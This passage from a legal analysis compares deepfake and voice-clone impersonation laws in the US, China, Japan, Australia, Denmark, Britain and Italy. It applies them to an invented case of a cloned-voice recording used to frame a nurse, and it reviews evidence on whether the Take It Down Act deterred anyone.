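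In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025. The law allowed parody only with a label in type as large as the largest text in the video, which would have filled the screen on Kohls's video. He struck down the second law because it conflicted with Section 230.

The first law required that a person know the material was false or recklessly disregard whether it was. That was the wrong state of mind to require, because every parodist knows that their material is false. Kohls differs from the person who framed Eiswert because he wasn't trying to make anyone believe that Harris had said those things.

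Harris is a prominent public figure, and the ruling doesn't directly threaten laws about private individuals. Mendez noted that people harmed by altered media already had claims such as defamation. But prosecutors can use the same general impersonation statute to charge someone for a fake of a mayor or a fake of a school cook. If a court finds that the statute restricts too much speech about the mayor, it may strike the statute down for both.

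### What intent leaves in and leaves out

Requiring intent to injure is not enough to keep an impersonation law from punishing protected speech. Political speech is often meant to injure, and in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) the Supreme Court protected a cruel parody of a famous minister even though it was plainly meant to hurt him. Pennsylvania's Act is less likely to punish protected speech than a law that requires only intent to injure, because it also requires that the fake be likely to deceive and that the defendant pass it off as real.

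Free speech groups still see room for abuse. Suppose a resident posts a realistic AI picture of a zoning officer asleep at his desk. The resident wants to embarrass the officer and doesn't label the picture because he thinks the joke is obvious, but some readers believe it. The officer is annoyed and complains to the police. A jury might well acquit the resident, but by then the police may have seized his computer.

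Tracy Pennycuick, the state senator who sponsored Act 35, says it preserves parody and satire, according to Pennsylvania Senate Republicans' *Pennycuick Bill Targeting Rise of Deepfake Scams Signed into Law* (2025). Neither term appears in the act. It exempts "constitutionally protected activity", which the Constitution already protects, and the resident can't tell in advance whether his picture qualifies. A label would give him a defence, but it would also spoil the joke, and he could raise the defence only after being charged. The exemption could easily have named satire without taking much protection from victims of serious fakes.

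Victims' advocates object to the intent requirement for the opposite reason. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American group that campaigns against image-based abuse, has long argued that many people who share intimate images without consent do it for money, status or amusement. In its 2017 survey, most of those who admitted doing so said they had not meant to hurt the person. Some were surely making excuses, but a prosecutor would still have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that they meant harm. A student who clones a classmate's voice as a joke can do as much damage as one who does it out of hatred.

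The label defence also has a downside for victims. A boy who posts a humiliating video of a classmate with "made with AI" across the bottom has probably not committed digital forgery in Pennsylvania, even though the classmate still has to face other students at school.

A gap in the law that predates AI affects the former officer's colleagues in the Testa case. If Testa put invented racist quotations beside ordinary photographs of them, as prosecutors appear to allege, their faces and voices were not computer-generated. Act 35 would not apply, even if many people believed the quotations, and the colleagues are not the victims in either of the two cyberstalking counts. They would have to sue Testa for defamation at their own expense.

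## Court rulings and new rights outside the United States

Most American impersonation laws depend on the impersonator's intent. In several other countries, the person impersonated can instead rely on a right in their own face and voice, or ask a regulator to act. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) counted 11 new laws, proposals and policies on harmful online information worldwide in 2016 and 71 in 2025. It also found that since 2023 new measures have focused more on platforms, on labelling where content comes from and on remedies for victims.

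Foreign laws differ most in how they treat fakes that are neither sexual nor used to sell anything, such as the Pikesville recording. American law gives private people the least help with these fakes.

### Beijing: a right in one's own voice

On 23 April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice artist, surnamed Yin, in a case much like the one against Lovo. A case summary from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, sets out the facts. Yin had made a recording for one company, which passed it to a second. The second used it to build software that could read any text aloud in her voice, and a third company bought the software and included it in its own product. Yin found out when she heard her voice narrating strangers' videos. According to Shine's *Voice actor compensated US$34,000 in China's first AI infringement case*, the clone was on sale in an app under the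 name "Moxiaoxuan".

The court relied on China's Civil Code. Article 1019 prohibits making, using or publishing someone's likeness without consent, and expressly prohibits forging it with information technology. Article 1023 extends the rules on likenesses to voices. The judges held that an AI-made voice is protected if the public, or people in the relevant field, can connect it with a particular person by its timbre, intonation and pronunciation.

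Yin had asked for 600,000 yuan. The court ordered the first two companies to pay 250,000 (about $34,500), an amount based partly on the price of similar products and how often people had played the clone. The third company owed no money because it had paid a reasonable price and didn't know that Yin had never agreed, but it and the second company had to apologise. ciplawyer.cn's *China’s first AI-generated voice infringement case upheld* (2024) reports that neither side appealed, so the ruling is final. The ruling does not bind other Chinese courts.

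Unlike New York's law, these articles of the Code don't require a commercial use. A Chinese teacher could therefore rely on them if a colleague cloned her voice to get her sacked. The general public would not recognise her voice, but WIPO's summary also mentions recognition by "the public within a certain scope", which could well include the staff and parents at one school. Damages would be harder to calculate because nobody pays to hear her speak.

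The apology might be worth more to her than money. Under Article 1000, it has to match the reach of the original wrong, and if the wrongdoer refuses, the court can publish its judgment in newspapers or online at the wrongdoer's expense. A demand for an apology has no time limit, whereas Eiswert had one year to sue for defamation in Maryland. American courts almost never order apologies. The teacher would still have to find out who made the recording. Yin could identify those responsible in her own case by tracing a product on sale.

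### Tokyo: a principle without an order

Kenjiro Tsuda, famous in Japan as the voice of Kento Nanami in the anime series *Jujutsu Kaisen*, sued TikTok's operator in November 2025. The suit concerned more than 180 videos from an anonymous account called "Nanami", which used a voice very like his to narrate urban legends and trivia. The account had over 210,000 followers and earned up to about $4,700 a month, according to *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda’s lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed* (Amber V, 2026). TikTok replied that the videos used a "generic male voice" and that the uploader claimed to have trained the software on a friend's voice.

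On 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court dismissed Tsuda's demand for deletion because the account and its videos were already gone. But it also recognised, for the first time in Japan, that the right of publicity can protect a voice. Yamaguchi's *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* quotes Judge Aya Takahashi as calling the voice "symbolic of individual personality, just like one's portrait". She considered it an infringement to use Tsuda's voice with the obvious aim of exploiting its commercial appeal. Other actors can cite that reasoning, although nobody has publicly identified the uploader in Tsuda's case.

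The commercial part of the reasoning offers almost no help to an unknown person, such as a school principal, whose voice neither attracts customers nor is associated with a product or business. In a 2012 case about the pop duo Pink Lady, Japan's Supreme Court held that the publicity right protects the power of a name or likeness to attract customers. Someone infringes it by using a likeness solely for that power, for example on merchandise or in an advertisement. Tsuda's other claim, under unfair competition law, generally requires a voice that consumers already associate with a product or business.

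The comparison with a portrait is more promising, because Japanese law also protects people's likenesses for personal reasons. In August 2026, a month before the ruling, a panel of scholars and lawyers explained how this protection applies to AI in the Ministry of Justice's *肖像、声等の無断利用による民事責任の在り方に関する検討会取りまとめ報告書* (2026), a guide to civil liability for using faces and voices without permission. The panel concluded that everyone has a right not to have their voice used without good reason, whether or not the voice has commercial value. A court would weigh the person's position and the purpose, manner and necessity of the use to decide whether it went beyond what people should have to tolerate in ordinary social life.

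The panel tested this right on hypothetical cases. In one, someone clones an actor's voice to read obscene text and posts the result. The panel thought this would very probably infringe the right, even without a profit motive, and that the answer would hardly change if the victim were an ordinary person. In another, someone posts a realistic video of an actor in a fight scene, purely out of curiosity. The panel thought this too might infringe the right, because people have an interest in keeping others from controlling their likeness or altering their public image.

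A private person has both of those interests, but the ministry's summary gives no example of a non-sexual fake of someone who isn't famous. The Pikesville recording seems a stronger case than the fight scene because it made a man appear to say shameful things. If a Japanese court agreed, it could award money for distress and order the poster or the platform to delete the recording. But the guidance doesn't bind courts, and no known Japanese ruling has favored a private person in this position.

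Private people would also have less protection against companies that make cloning tools. The panel thought a company could infringe the publicity right by charging for software and advertising how easily it imitates celebrities. That argument depends on the celebrities' power to attract customers, so it would not help a student whose classmate used the same software on her.

Indian lawyers are debating the same divide. Courts in Delhi and Mumbai have protected film stars and singers, including Anil Kapoor in 2023 and Arijit Singh in 2024, against AI copies that exploit their fame. Critics object that personality rights developed in such cases fail to protect people depicted in fakes with no commercial purpose. Chaurasia (2026), in *Rethinking Personality Rights In Age Of Non-Commercial Deepfakes*, asks readers to imagine finding a video of themselves giving a speech they never gave. The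 critics are right about who wins these orders, but they may overstate the gap in the law. India's constitutional right to privacy belongs to everyone, and since 2021 platforms have had to act on an individual's complaint about electronic impersonation, including morphed images. But ordinary people mostly lack the means to go to a high court when a platform ignores them.

### Australia: a regulator that can sue

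In Australia, a victim of a sexual deepfake can complain to the eSafety Commissioner, a regulator that can order the image's removal and take the poster to court. The first civil penalty case under the Online Safety Act 2021 was against Anthony Rotondo. eSafety's *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women* describes several of his targets as "high-profile", so they may not have been private individuals, but the complaints process is the same for everyone.

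Between November 2022 and May 2023, Rotondo posted 12 sexual deepfakes of six people who lived in Australia. He found a picture of each person online, uploaded it to a webpage that generated nudes, and posted the result on a site for deepfake pornography. When the regulator emailed him a removal notice, he replied that he didn't live in Australia and that the notice "means nothing to me". He then posted six more fakes, some in retaliation against people involved in issuing the notice.

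In September 2025, Longbottom (2025), the judge in *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)*, ordered Rotondo to pay A$343,500 plus the regulator's costs. The penalty was between A$15,000 and A$18,500 for each fake he posted before the notice, A$35,000 for each one after it, and a total of A$40,000 for ignoring the regulator's two orders. The penalty goes to the government, not to the women. The government may not receive much, because Rotondo told the court he had no money.

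Several features of the scheme would suit private people. A victim can complain without knowing who posted the image and doesn't need a lawyer. The regulator only has to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, and it can order the poster to remove the image, normally within 24 hours. Rotondo argued that the images were not defamatory and that the women first had to win defamation suits. Longbottom rejected both arguments as irrelevant.

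The Act covers an image that "appears to depict" the person, so the fake doesn't have to be convincing. One of the women described hers as "clearly a fake video" but said she still felt violated. Under the American Take It Down Act, Rotondo could have argued that such a video was too obviously fake for a conviction.

Enforcement was much slower than the 24-hour deadline suggests. The first two fakes stayed online for almost a year. They came down only after Rotondo visited Australia on holiday, Queensland police arrested him over other matters, and he gave investigators his login details. Longbottom accepted that the fakes would probably never have been removed without Rotondo's cooperation. If he had stayed abroad, they might have remained online until the site removed them or closed.

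The main limit is that an "intimate image" must be visual and generally has to show nudity, underwear or a sexual act. The definition also includes one kind of non-sexual picture, which shows someone in a private setting without religious or cultural clothing that they always wear in public. A realistic fake of a Muslim woman without her headscarf could therefore qualify.

The scheme would not cover a fake recording of a principal. A separate part of the Act covers serious online abuse of adults, but only if the material seems intended to cause serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. Damage to a career or reputation is not enough by itself.

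Australia could extend the removal scheme to all fakes, but this would make the regulator's job much harder. Posting a nude image without consent is unlawful whether the image is real or fake, so the regulator can order its removal without establishing which it is. But a genuine recording of a principal insulting his students would be lawful to share and of obvious public interest, so an official would have to decide within a day whether the voice was synthetic. That took forensic experts and detectives months in the Pikesville case.

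### Denmark: a right against realistic copies

Denmark's government has proposed a right against AI impersonation. Its bill, introduced on 8 October 2026 (Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026)), would prohibit sharing lifelike digital copies of a person's appearance or voice without consent (The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026)). Culture minister Zenia Stampe, who says someone turned a picture of her into a video without her consent, hoped the bill would take effect at the turn of the year (B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026)).

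The Danish bill was apparently not in force in early December. *Denmark's unique deepfake law* (Olson, 2026), a law firm's sponsored article, already refers to a "new deepfake regime", but no report of a final vote has been found.

The culture ministry's earlier draft, published in July 2025, shows most clearly how the right would work, although the 2026 bill may differ. The ministry proposed to put the right in the Copyright Act and give it to everyone, famous or not, until 50 years after their death. The draft exempted satire, parody and social criticism, unless the fake was misinformation that seriously endangered someone's rights or important interests. A victim could demand removal and claim compensation, but the person who posted the fake would not face a new criminal penalty.

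A right to removal is useful mainly because of the European Union's Digital Services Act, under which a platform can lose its protection from liability if it learns of illegal content and doesn't act promptly. A platform can now reject a complaint about a non-sexual fake by saying that the fake isn't clearly illegal, but it can no longer do so if Danish law prohibits sharing the fake without consent. The Digital Services Act also entitles the person who posted the content to reasons for its removal and a way to challenge it, safeguards that the Take It Down Act lacks.

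Suppose a waitress finds a realistic video online in which she seems to mock disabled customers. The draft would give her more protection than any other law discussed here. She would have to show only that the video was a realistic digital copy of her and that she had not agreed to it. She would not have to prove that anyone meant to harm her, made money from the video or believed it.

As with the NO FAKES Act, a dishonest person could invoke the right to suppress genuine footage. The draft also covered only copies made available to the public. It would not apply to a clone in a scam call, and probably not to a recording emailed to three colleagues, at least until one of them posts it.

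### Britain and Italy: specific crimes

British prosecutors have won convictions over deepfakes of private people, but the offences cover only intimate images. Since January 2024 it has been a crime in England and Wales to share, without consent, an image that shows or appears to show another person in an intimate state. The basic offence carries up to six months in prison and requires no intent to harm. The maximum rises to two years if the sharer wanted to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or acted for sexual gratification. A man who posts an intimate fake of a colleague as a joke can therefore be guilty, whereas Virginia's 2019 law requires malice.

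In April 2025 Brandon Tyler, from Essex, received five years in prison for using an internet forum to post sexual deepfakes of women he knew, with some of their personal details. He had admitted sharing intimate images as well as harassment. As in Strahler's case, the additional offence helped produce a sentence longer than the maximum for sharing a single fake.

Since February 2026 it has also been a crime in England and Wales to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to. The accountant who makes sexual fakes of his colleagues and never shares them would be guilty there, but not under American federal law, which requires publication or a threat. If he instead faked a video of a colleague confessing to theft and sent it to their boss, neither offence would apply. She would have to rely on older laws, such as harassment or defamation.

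Italy's newer offence is a much better fit for that video. Article 612-quater of the Criminal Code, in force since 10 October 2025, punishes anyone who causes "unjust harm" to a person by spreading AI-made or AI-altered images, video or voices of them without their consent. The material must be able to deceive people about whether it is genuine. The penalty is one to five years in prison.

The Pikesville recording would probably meet every element of the offence. The article expressly covers voices, so a court would not have to struggle with a definition like Maryland's. The harm doesn't have to be financial or psychological, and a lost reputation seems to qualify. Someone who knowingly passes on another person's fake can also be guilty, which is doubtful under Pennsylvania's Act 35. The offence does not cover an obvious fake or one spliced together without AI.

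Prosecutors normally need a formal complaint from the victim, who must file it within three months of learning of the offence. That is a short time for someone still trying to persuade an employer that a recording is fake, but the complaint doesn't have to name a suspect. Victims can also claim damages within the criminal case, so they may not need a separate lawsuit. No conviction under the article has come to light, and courts have yet to settle how serious the harm must be. It is unclear, for example, whether a student has suffered enough if classmates laugh at a realistic fake for an afternoon.

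## One invented case under old and new statutes

The real cases differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much depended on the law and how much on the facts, so this section uses an invented case to make the comparison easier. A man clones the voice of a nurse he used to work with and fakes a recording of her admitting that she stole cash from patients. He posts the clip once in a local Facebook group, with her name and the name of her hospital. The hospital suspends her without pay for six weeks before it accepts that the clip is fake, and she loses $10,000 in wages. She is upset but doesn't need treatment.

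### Ohio: no AI impersonation law

By 30 July 2026, 49 states had passed at least one deepfake law, according to *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (Ryan, 2026). The exception is probably Ohio. In April, *15 deepfake bills enacted so far this year* (Ballotpedia, 2026) listed Alaska, Missouri and Ohio as the only states without a deepfake law. In November, *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported that Ohio still had no substantial regulation of AI.

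Ohio prosecutors could charge the man with telecommunications harassment, which includes knowingly posting an audio statement online to abuse, threaten or harass someone. One post is enough, and the charge doesn't depend on how he made the recording or whether anyone believed it. A first offence carries up to 180 days in jail.

His purpose is the element most likely to fail. He could say he wanted to warn patients, but that excuse is weak because he invented the confession. A court might also read "harass" narrowly to protect free speech, as the Third Circuit did with the federal cyberstalking statute. Ohio's identity fraud law fits less well because it applies only when someone poses as another person or presents that person's details as their own, and the man did neither.

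The nurse's best claim is for defamation. Courts generally presume that a false accusation of stealing from patients causes damage, so she could seek damages for harm to her reputation as well as for lost wages, though she could collect only if the man has money. She can't use Ohio's right of publicity because it requires that a person's identity have commercial value and that the use be commercial. H.B. 185 would remove both requirements (Briggs, 2025, *H.B. 185 Bill Analysis*).

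Another bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *Sub. S. B. No. 163*, would prohibit identity fraud using a replica of a person. The state Senate passed it on 20 May 2026 and the House received it six days later, according to FastDemocracy's *Regards AI images, simulated child porn, replica identity fraud*. The bill would also require a watermark on AI-made images and videos (Fleeson and Keller, 2026, *S.B. 163 Bill Analysis*), but a visible mark would not help with a voice clip. Trau reported that lawmakers would probably not pass any AI regulation before their December deadline. Bills that miss it have to start again in the next legislature.

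### Maryland and Pennsylvania: two new crimes

In Maryland, the man could be charged with the felony created in 2026, which carries up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The nurse's lost wages count as economic damage. If the hospital had suspended her on full pay, prosecutors might have had to prove serious emotional distress, and it is doubtful they could have, because she didn't need treatment.

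Fraudulent intent is the element most likely to fail, since the man acted out of a grudge and gained nothing. The misdemeanour of using someone's identifying information to cause harm has the same weakness. It otherwise fits the case, because the Maryland General Assembly counts a person's name and place of employment as identifying information.

The nurse could sue under the felony provision for an order against the man and probably for her wages. She would probably have three years to sue, Maryland's general limit for civil claims, compared with one year for defamation. The state attorney general can also bring the criminal case if the local prosecutor doesn't.

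Pennsylvania's digital forgery law covers non-sexual fakes, so prosecutors there could charge the man under it. He would face up to five years in this case. He made the clip and passed it off as genuine, so the main dispute would be whether an intent to "injure" includes an intent to damage someone's reputation or job. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that the injury happened, so if the hospital had exposed the fake within an hour, Pennsylvania's charge would be more likely to succeed than Maryland's.

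The Pennsylvania statute would help the nurse less, because she couldn't sue under it. A judge could require the man to repay her lost wages as a condition of his probation. Otherwise she would have to sue for defamation within a year.

### Federal law

The Take It Down Act doesn't apply to a non-sexual voice clip. Wire fraud doesn't fit because the man wasn't after money or property. A cyberstalking charge would probably fail because he posted only once.

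Federal identity theft is a more interesting possibility, because the connected crime can be a state felony. This form of digital forgery is a misdemeanour in Pennsylvania, as is a first harassment offence in Ohio, but Maryland's new offence is a felony. Federal prosecutors in Maryland could therefore argue that the man used the nurse's name in connection with a state felony. The maximum sentence would normally be five years, and the nurse could seek restitution for the time she spent repairing the damage. But no court appears to have considered this argument, and a federal prosecutor is unlikely to try it over one post.

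Federal law gives the nurse no claim of her own against the man. The NO FAKES Act, which Congress has not passed, would be the first federal law to give her one, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026). It would also let her demand that Facebook remove the clip.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the man emails the clip only to the nurse's manager. The nurse loses any false light claim but can still sue for defamation. Courts usually protect honest complaints to an employer, but not ones the sender knows are false. Maryland's felony doesn't require an audience. Pennsylvania's offence requires him to "distribute" the fake, and one email probably counts. Because he hasn't posted anything online, Ohio prosecutors would have to rely on a related provision about harassing messages and show that an email to the hospital was aimed at the nurse.

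If he labels the clip a joke, it matters where he puts the label. Pennsylvania's defence for labelled fakes requires only "reasonable action". A line in the Facebook post might be enough, even though it would be lost if someone downloaded the clip and reshared it. A clear label would also make fraudulent intent hard to prove in Maryland and could defeat a defamation claim.

Ohio has no AI law, but it might have the strongest case over the joke because its harassment charge doesn't require deception. The man would then have a better free speech defence. He could cite Judge Mendez's ruling against California's election law, which California appealed in September 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* (2026). But the ruling would help him only a little, because a joke about a private nurse is not political satire.

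The nurse would have many more options if the man instead posted a realistic sexual video of her. The Take It Down Act would apply, and Facebook would have to remove the video within 48 hours of a valid request. WashU Law's *Explicit Images* notes that the Act doesn't displace state laws on such images. A 2025 Maryland law lets the person depicted sue for defamation or invasion of privacy and lets the court award her legal fees, according to *Maryland General Assembly*, UMBC's guide to deepfake bills. None of these laws would help her if the man posted only sexual audio.

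He could also use the clone to phone the nurse's mother, confess to the thefts and beg for $5,000 to repay the patients. That is fraud in every state. The hardest part of proving federal wire fraud could be showing that a call or payment crossed a state line, because everyone involved may live in the same town. Maryland could treat the nurse and her mother as two victims, which would double the maximum sentence for its felony, but a restitution order would mainly repay the mother.

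If the man makes the clip but never shares it, the nurse has no defamation claim, and Pennsylvania's offence doesn't apply. Maryland prosecutors might still charge him with creating a "false record", if a court accepts that a voice clip is one. They would also need evidence that he planned to harm her, such as a message to a friend.

If nobody can identify him, all the charges still apply in principle. Maryland sets no deadline for prosecuting its felony, so he could still be tried if he were identified much later. The nurse's defamation claim is more urgent because all three states allow only one year to sue. In the meantime, she could sue him as a John Doe, as Eiswert could have done.

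| What changes | Ohio | Maryland | Pennsylvania | Federal law | What the nurse could receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Harassment, 180 days | Felony, 5 years | Digital forgery, 5 years | Probably nothing | Defamation damages; also a statutory claim in Maryland |
| Sent only to the hospital | Harassment, but harder to prove | Felony, 5 years | Digital forgery, 5 years | Probably nothing | Much the same, without false light |
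| Labelled a joke | Harassment, with a stronger free speech defence | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Little, if the label is clear |
| Sexual video | Possibly harassment | Intimate-image crime or felony, up to 5 years | Intimate-image crime or digital forgery, up to 5 years | Take It Down Act, 2 years | Removal, restitution and damages; also legal fees in Maryland |
| Used to get the mother's money | Theft and identity fraud | Felony, 10 years if there are two victims | Digital forgery, 7 years | Wire fraud, 20 years, plus 2 for aggravated identity theft | Little; her mother gets the repayment |
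| Never shared | Nothing | Possibly felony, 5 years | Nothing | Nothing | Probably nothing |
| Maker unknown | Nobody to charge | Nobody to charge | Nobody to charge | Nobody to charge | Nothing unless she can identify him |

The prison terms are maximums, and a first offender would usually receive much less. None of these laws gets the nurse back to work. She has to convince the hospital to let her return, probably before any court has heard the case.

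### How many states have such laws

Ryan reports that 48 states had laws on sexual deepfakes on 30 July 2026. Some states covered only child sexual abuse material, some covered only intimate images of adults, and 36 covered both. In January, Ballotpedia had counted only 18 states that covered both. New laws may explain part of that increase, but the number of states with any law on sexual deepfakes rose by only two, so Ballotpedia may also have changed how it classifies laws.

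Other trackers use narrower definitions. MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) says only that "over half" of states have made nonconsensual explicit deepfakes a crime. A nurse who wants to know whether her state protects her needs to check whether its law covers adults.

By early December 2026, at least six states had laws on other harmful fakes of private people, though no tracker appears to count them. That total excludes older online impersonation laws, such as those in California, New York and Texas. Pennsylvania, Maryland, Washington, New Jersey and Tennessee have newer laws that cover some of these fakes, and Orrick's *US AI Law Tracker* lists a general deepfake law that Arizona passed in 2024. Arizona lets any citizen ask a court to declare that a recording is a digital impersonation. The nurse might find such a ruling more useful than damages, because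 she could show it to the hospital.

Legislatures have concentrated on other subjects, mainly sexual and political content. Of the 64 deepfake laws that states adopted between January and 10 July 2025, 42 concerned sexual content and 8 concerned political communications, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025). About 14 covered everything else, including rules for technology companies. Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo (2025) likewise found in *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* that most of the 319 state bills proposed from 2019 to 2024 focused on political or sexual content.

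An analysis by DU CAID offers a partial explanation. It counts more bills on fraud, defamation and commercial impersonation than on any other deepfake subject. This conflicts with Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo's finding, perhaps because the two sort bills differently. But it finds that these broader bills are less likely to become law. A sexual fake has an obvious victim and resembles things the law already prohibits, whereas a general ban has to allow jokes, films and political speech.

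### Prosecutions so far

There appears to be no official count of prosecutions under the newer laws. Three people are publicly known to have been charged under the Take It Down Act. Strahler was convicted, while the cases against Shannon and Hernandez had not ended in convictions by July 2026. Prosecutors may have charged others without publicity. Florida has charged at least three more people under its law on sexual deepfakes.

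There are no known prosecutions under Pennsylvania's digital forgery law or Maryland's new felony. Maryland's law had been in force for only two months by early December, so the lack of cases there means little yet. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services assumed that the original bill would apply to only a few cases, although the public defender's office expected enough extra work for one more lawyer. The lack of known cases is more surprising in Pennsylvania, where the law has been in force for 15 months. Police may not know about the offence, or prosecutors may prefer familiar charges such as harassment and theft.

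Most of these laws are also very new. Ryan reports that states enacted 87% of their deepfake laws in 2024 or later.

### Whether the Take It Down Act deterred anyone

The best evidence on deterrence comes from *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025), which examines the effect of two events in the spring of 2025. On 28 April the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which made it almost certain to become law. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed after losing a service provider.

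The researchers counted weekly posts on 4chan and two unnamed pornographic sites from November 2024 to September 2025. On the unnamed sites, they also counted newly active contributors, meaning people who had not posted in the previous two months. For each section likely to contain fakes, they estimated what would have happened without the two events using a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other pornographic sections on the same site that had followed a similar trend before the events.

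To check whether a gap could be chance, they repeated the calculation, treating each of the other sections in turn as the affected one. The p-value below is the share of all sections, including the one actually affected, that departed from their controls at least as sharply as it did.

| Section | Measure | Average weekly difference from the control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 0.100 |
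| Site A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | +737.1 | 0.037 |
| Site A, fakes and deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 0.037 |
| Site B, AI-generated | Posts | +102.7 | 0.020 |
| Site B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 0.018 |
| Site B, fakes | Posts | +17.0 | 0.535 |
| Site B, celebrities | Posts | −64.8 | 0.167 |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treat the first five results as significant. The 4chan result, at 0.100, is above the usual threshold of 0.05, but that was the lowest possible value with only ten sections to compare.

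The researchers read the text of 1,000 posts that opened discussions on 4chan and found that 86.1% asked for sexual fakes. Most seemed to concern private individuals, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates.

This is good evidence that the Act's passage did not cause a general fall in activity on these sites. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the two events caused the increases. AI image tools were improving throughout the period, which would tend to raise activity in sections for AI images more than in others. On site A the rise began in mid-March, before either event. The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the Act or reacted to a British online safety deadline on 16 March. When the researchers moved the starting point back to that date, the average gap in posts was similar, at 762.7 a week. Site B's "AI-generated"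 section may also include pictures of people who don't exist.

The two events happened too close together for the study to separate their effects. Some users may have moved from MrDeepfakes to the other sites, so the increases don't show that the total number of sexual deepfakes online grew.

The data also end before the first conviction under the Act and before its removal duty began in May 2026. The study therefore measures how people reacted to a law that authorities had barely begun to enforce. But enforcement may not change much on these sites, because Site A appeared to ignore removal requests and 4chan posts usually vanish within days, often before anyone could act on a request.

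The results are weak evidence about impersonation in general. Forum users who post fakes for strangers may reasonably expect that nobody will trace them. The man who framed the nurse had one target and an obvious grudge, so the police would probably question him early. The threat of prison might therefore deter him more, though it might make no difference if he acted in anger. A scammer in another country has other reasons to ignore American law. There appears to be no comparable study of voice clones or non-sexual fakes. One would be difficult to carry out, because a fake sent to one employer or played over the phone leaves no public post to count.
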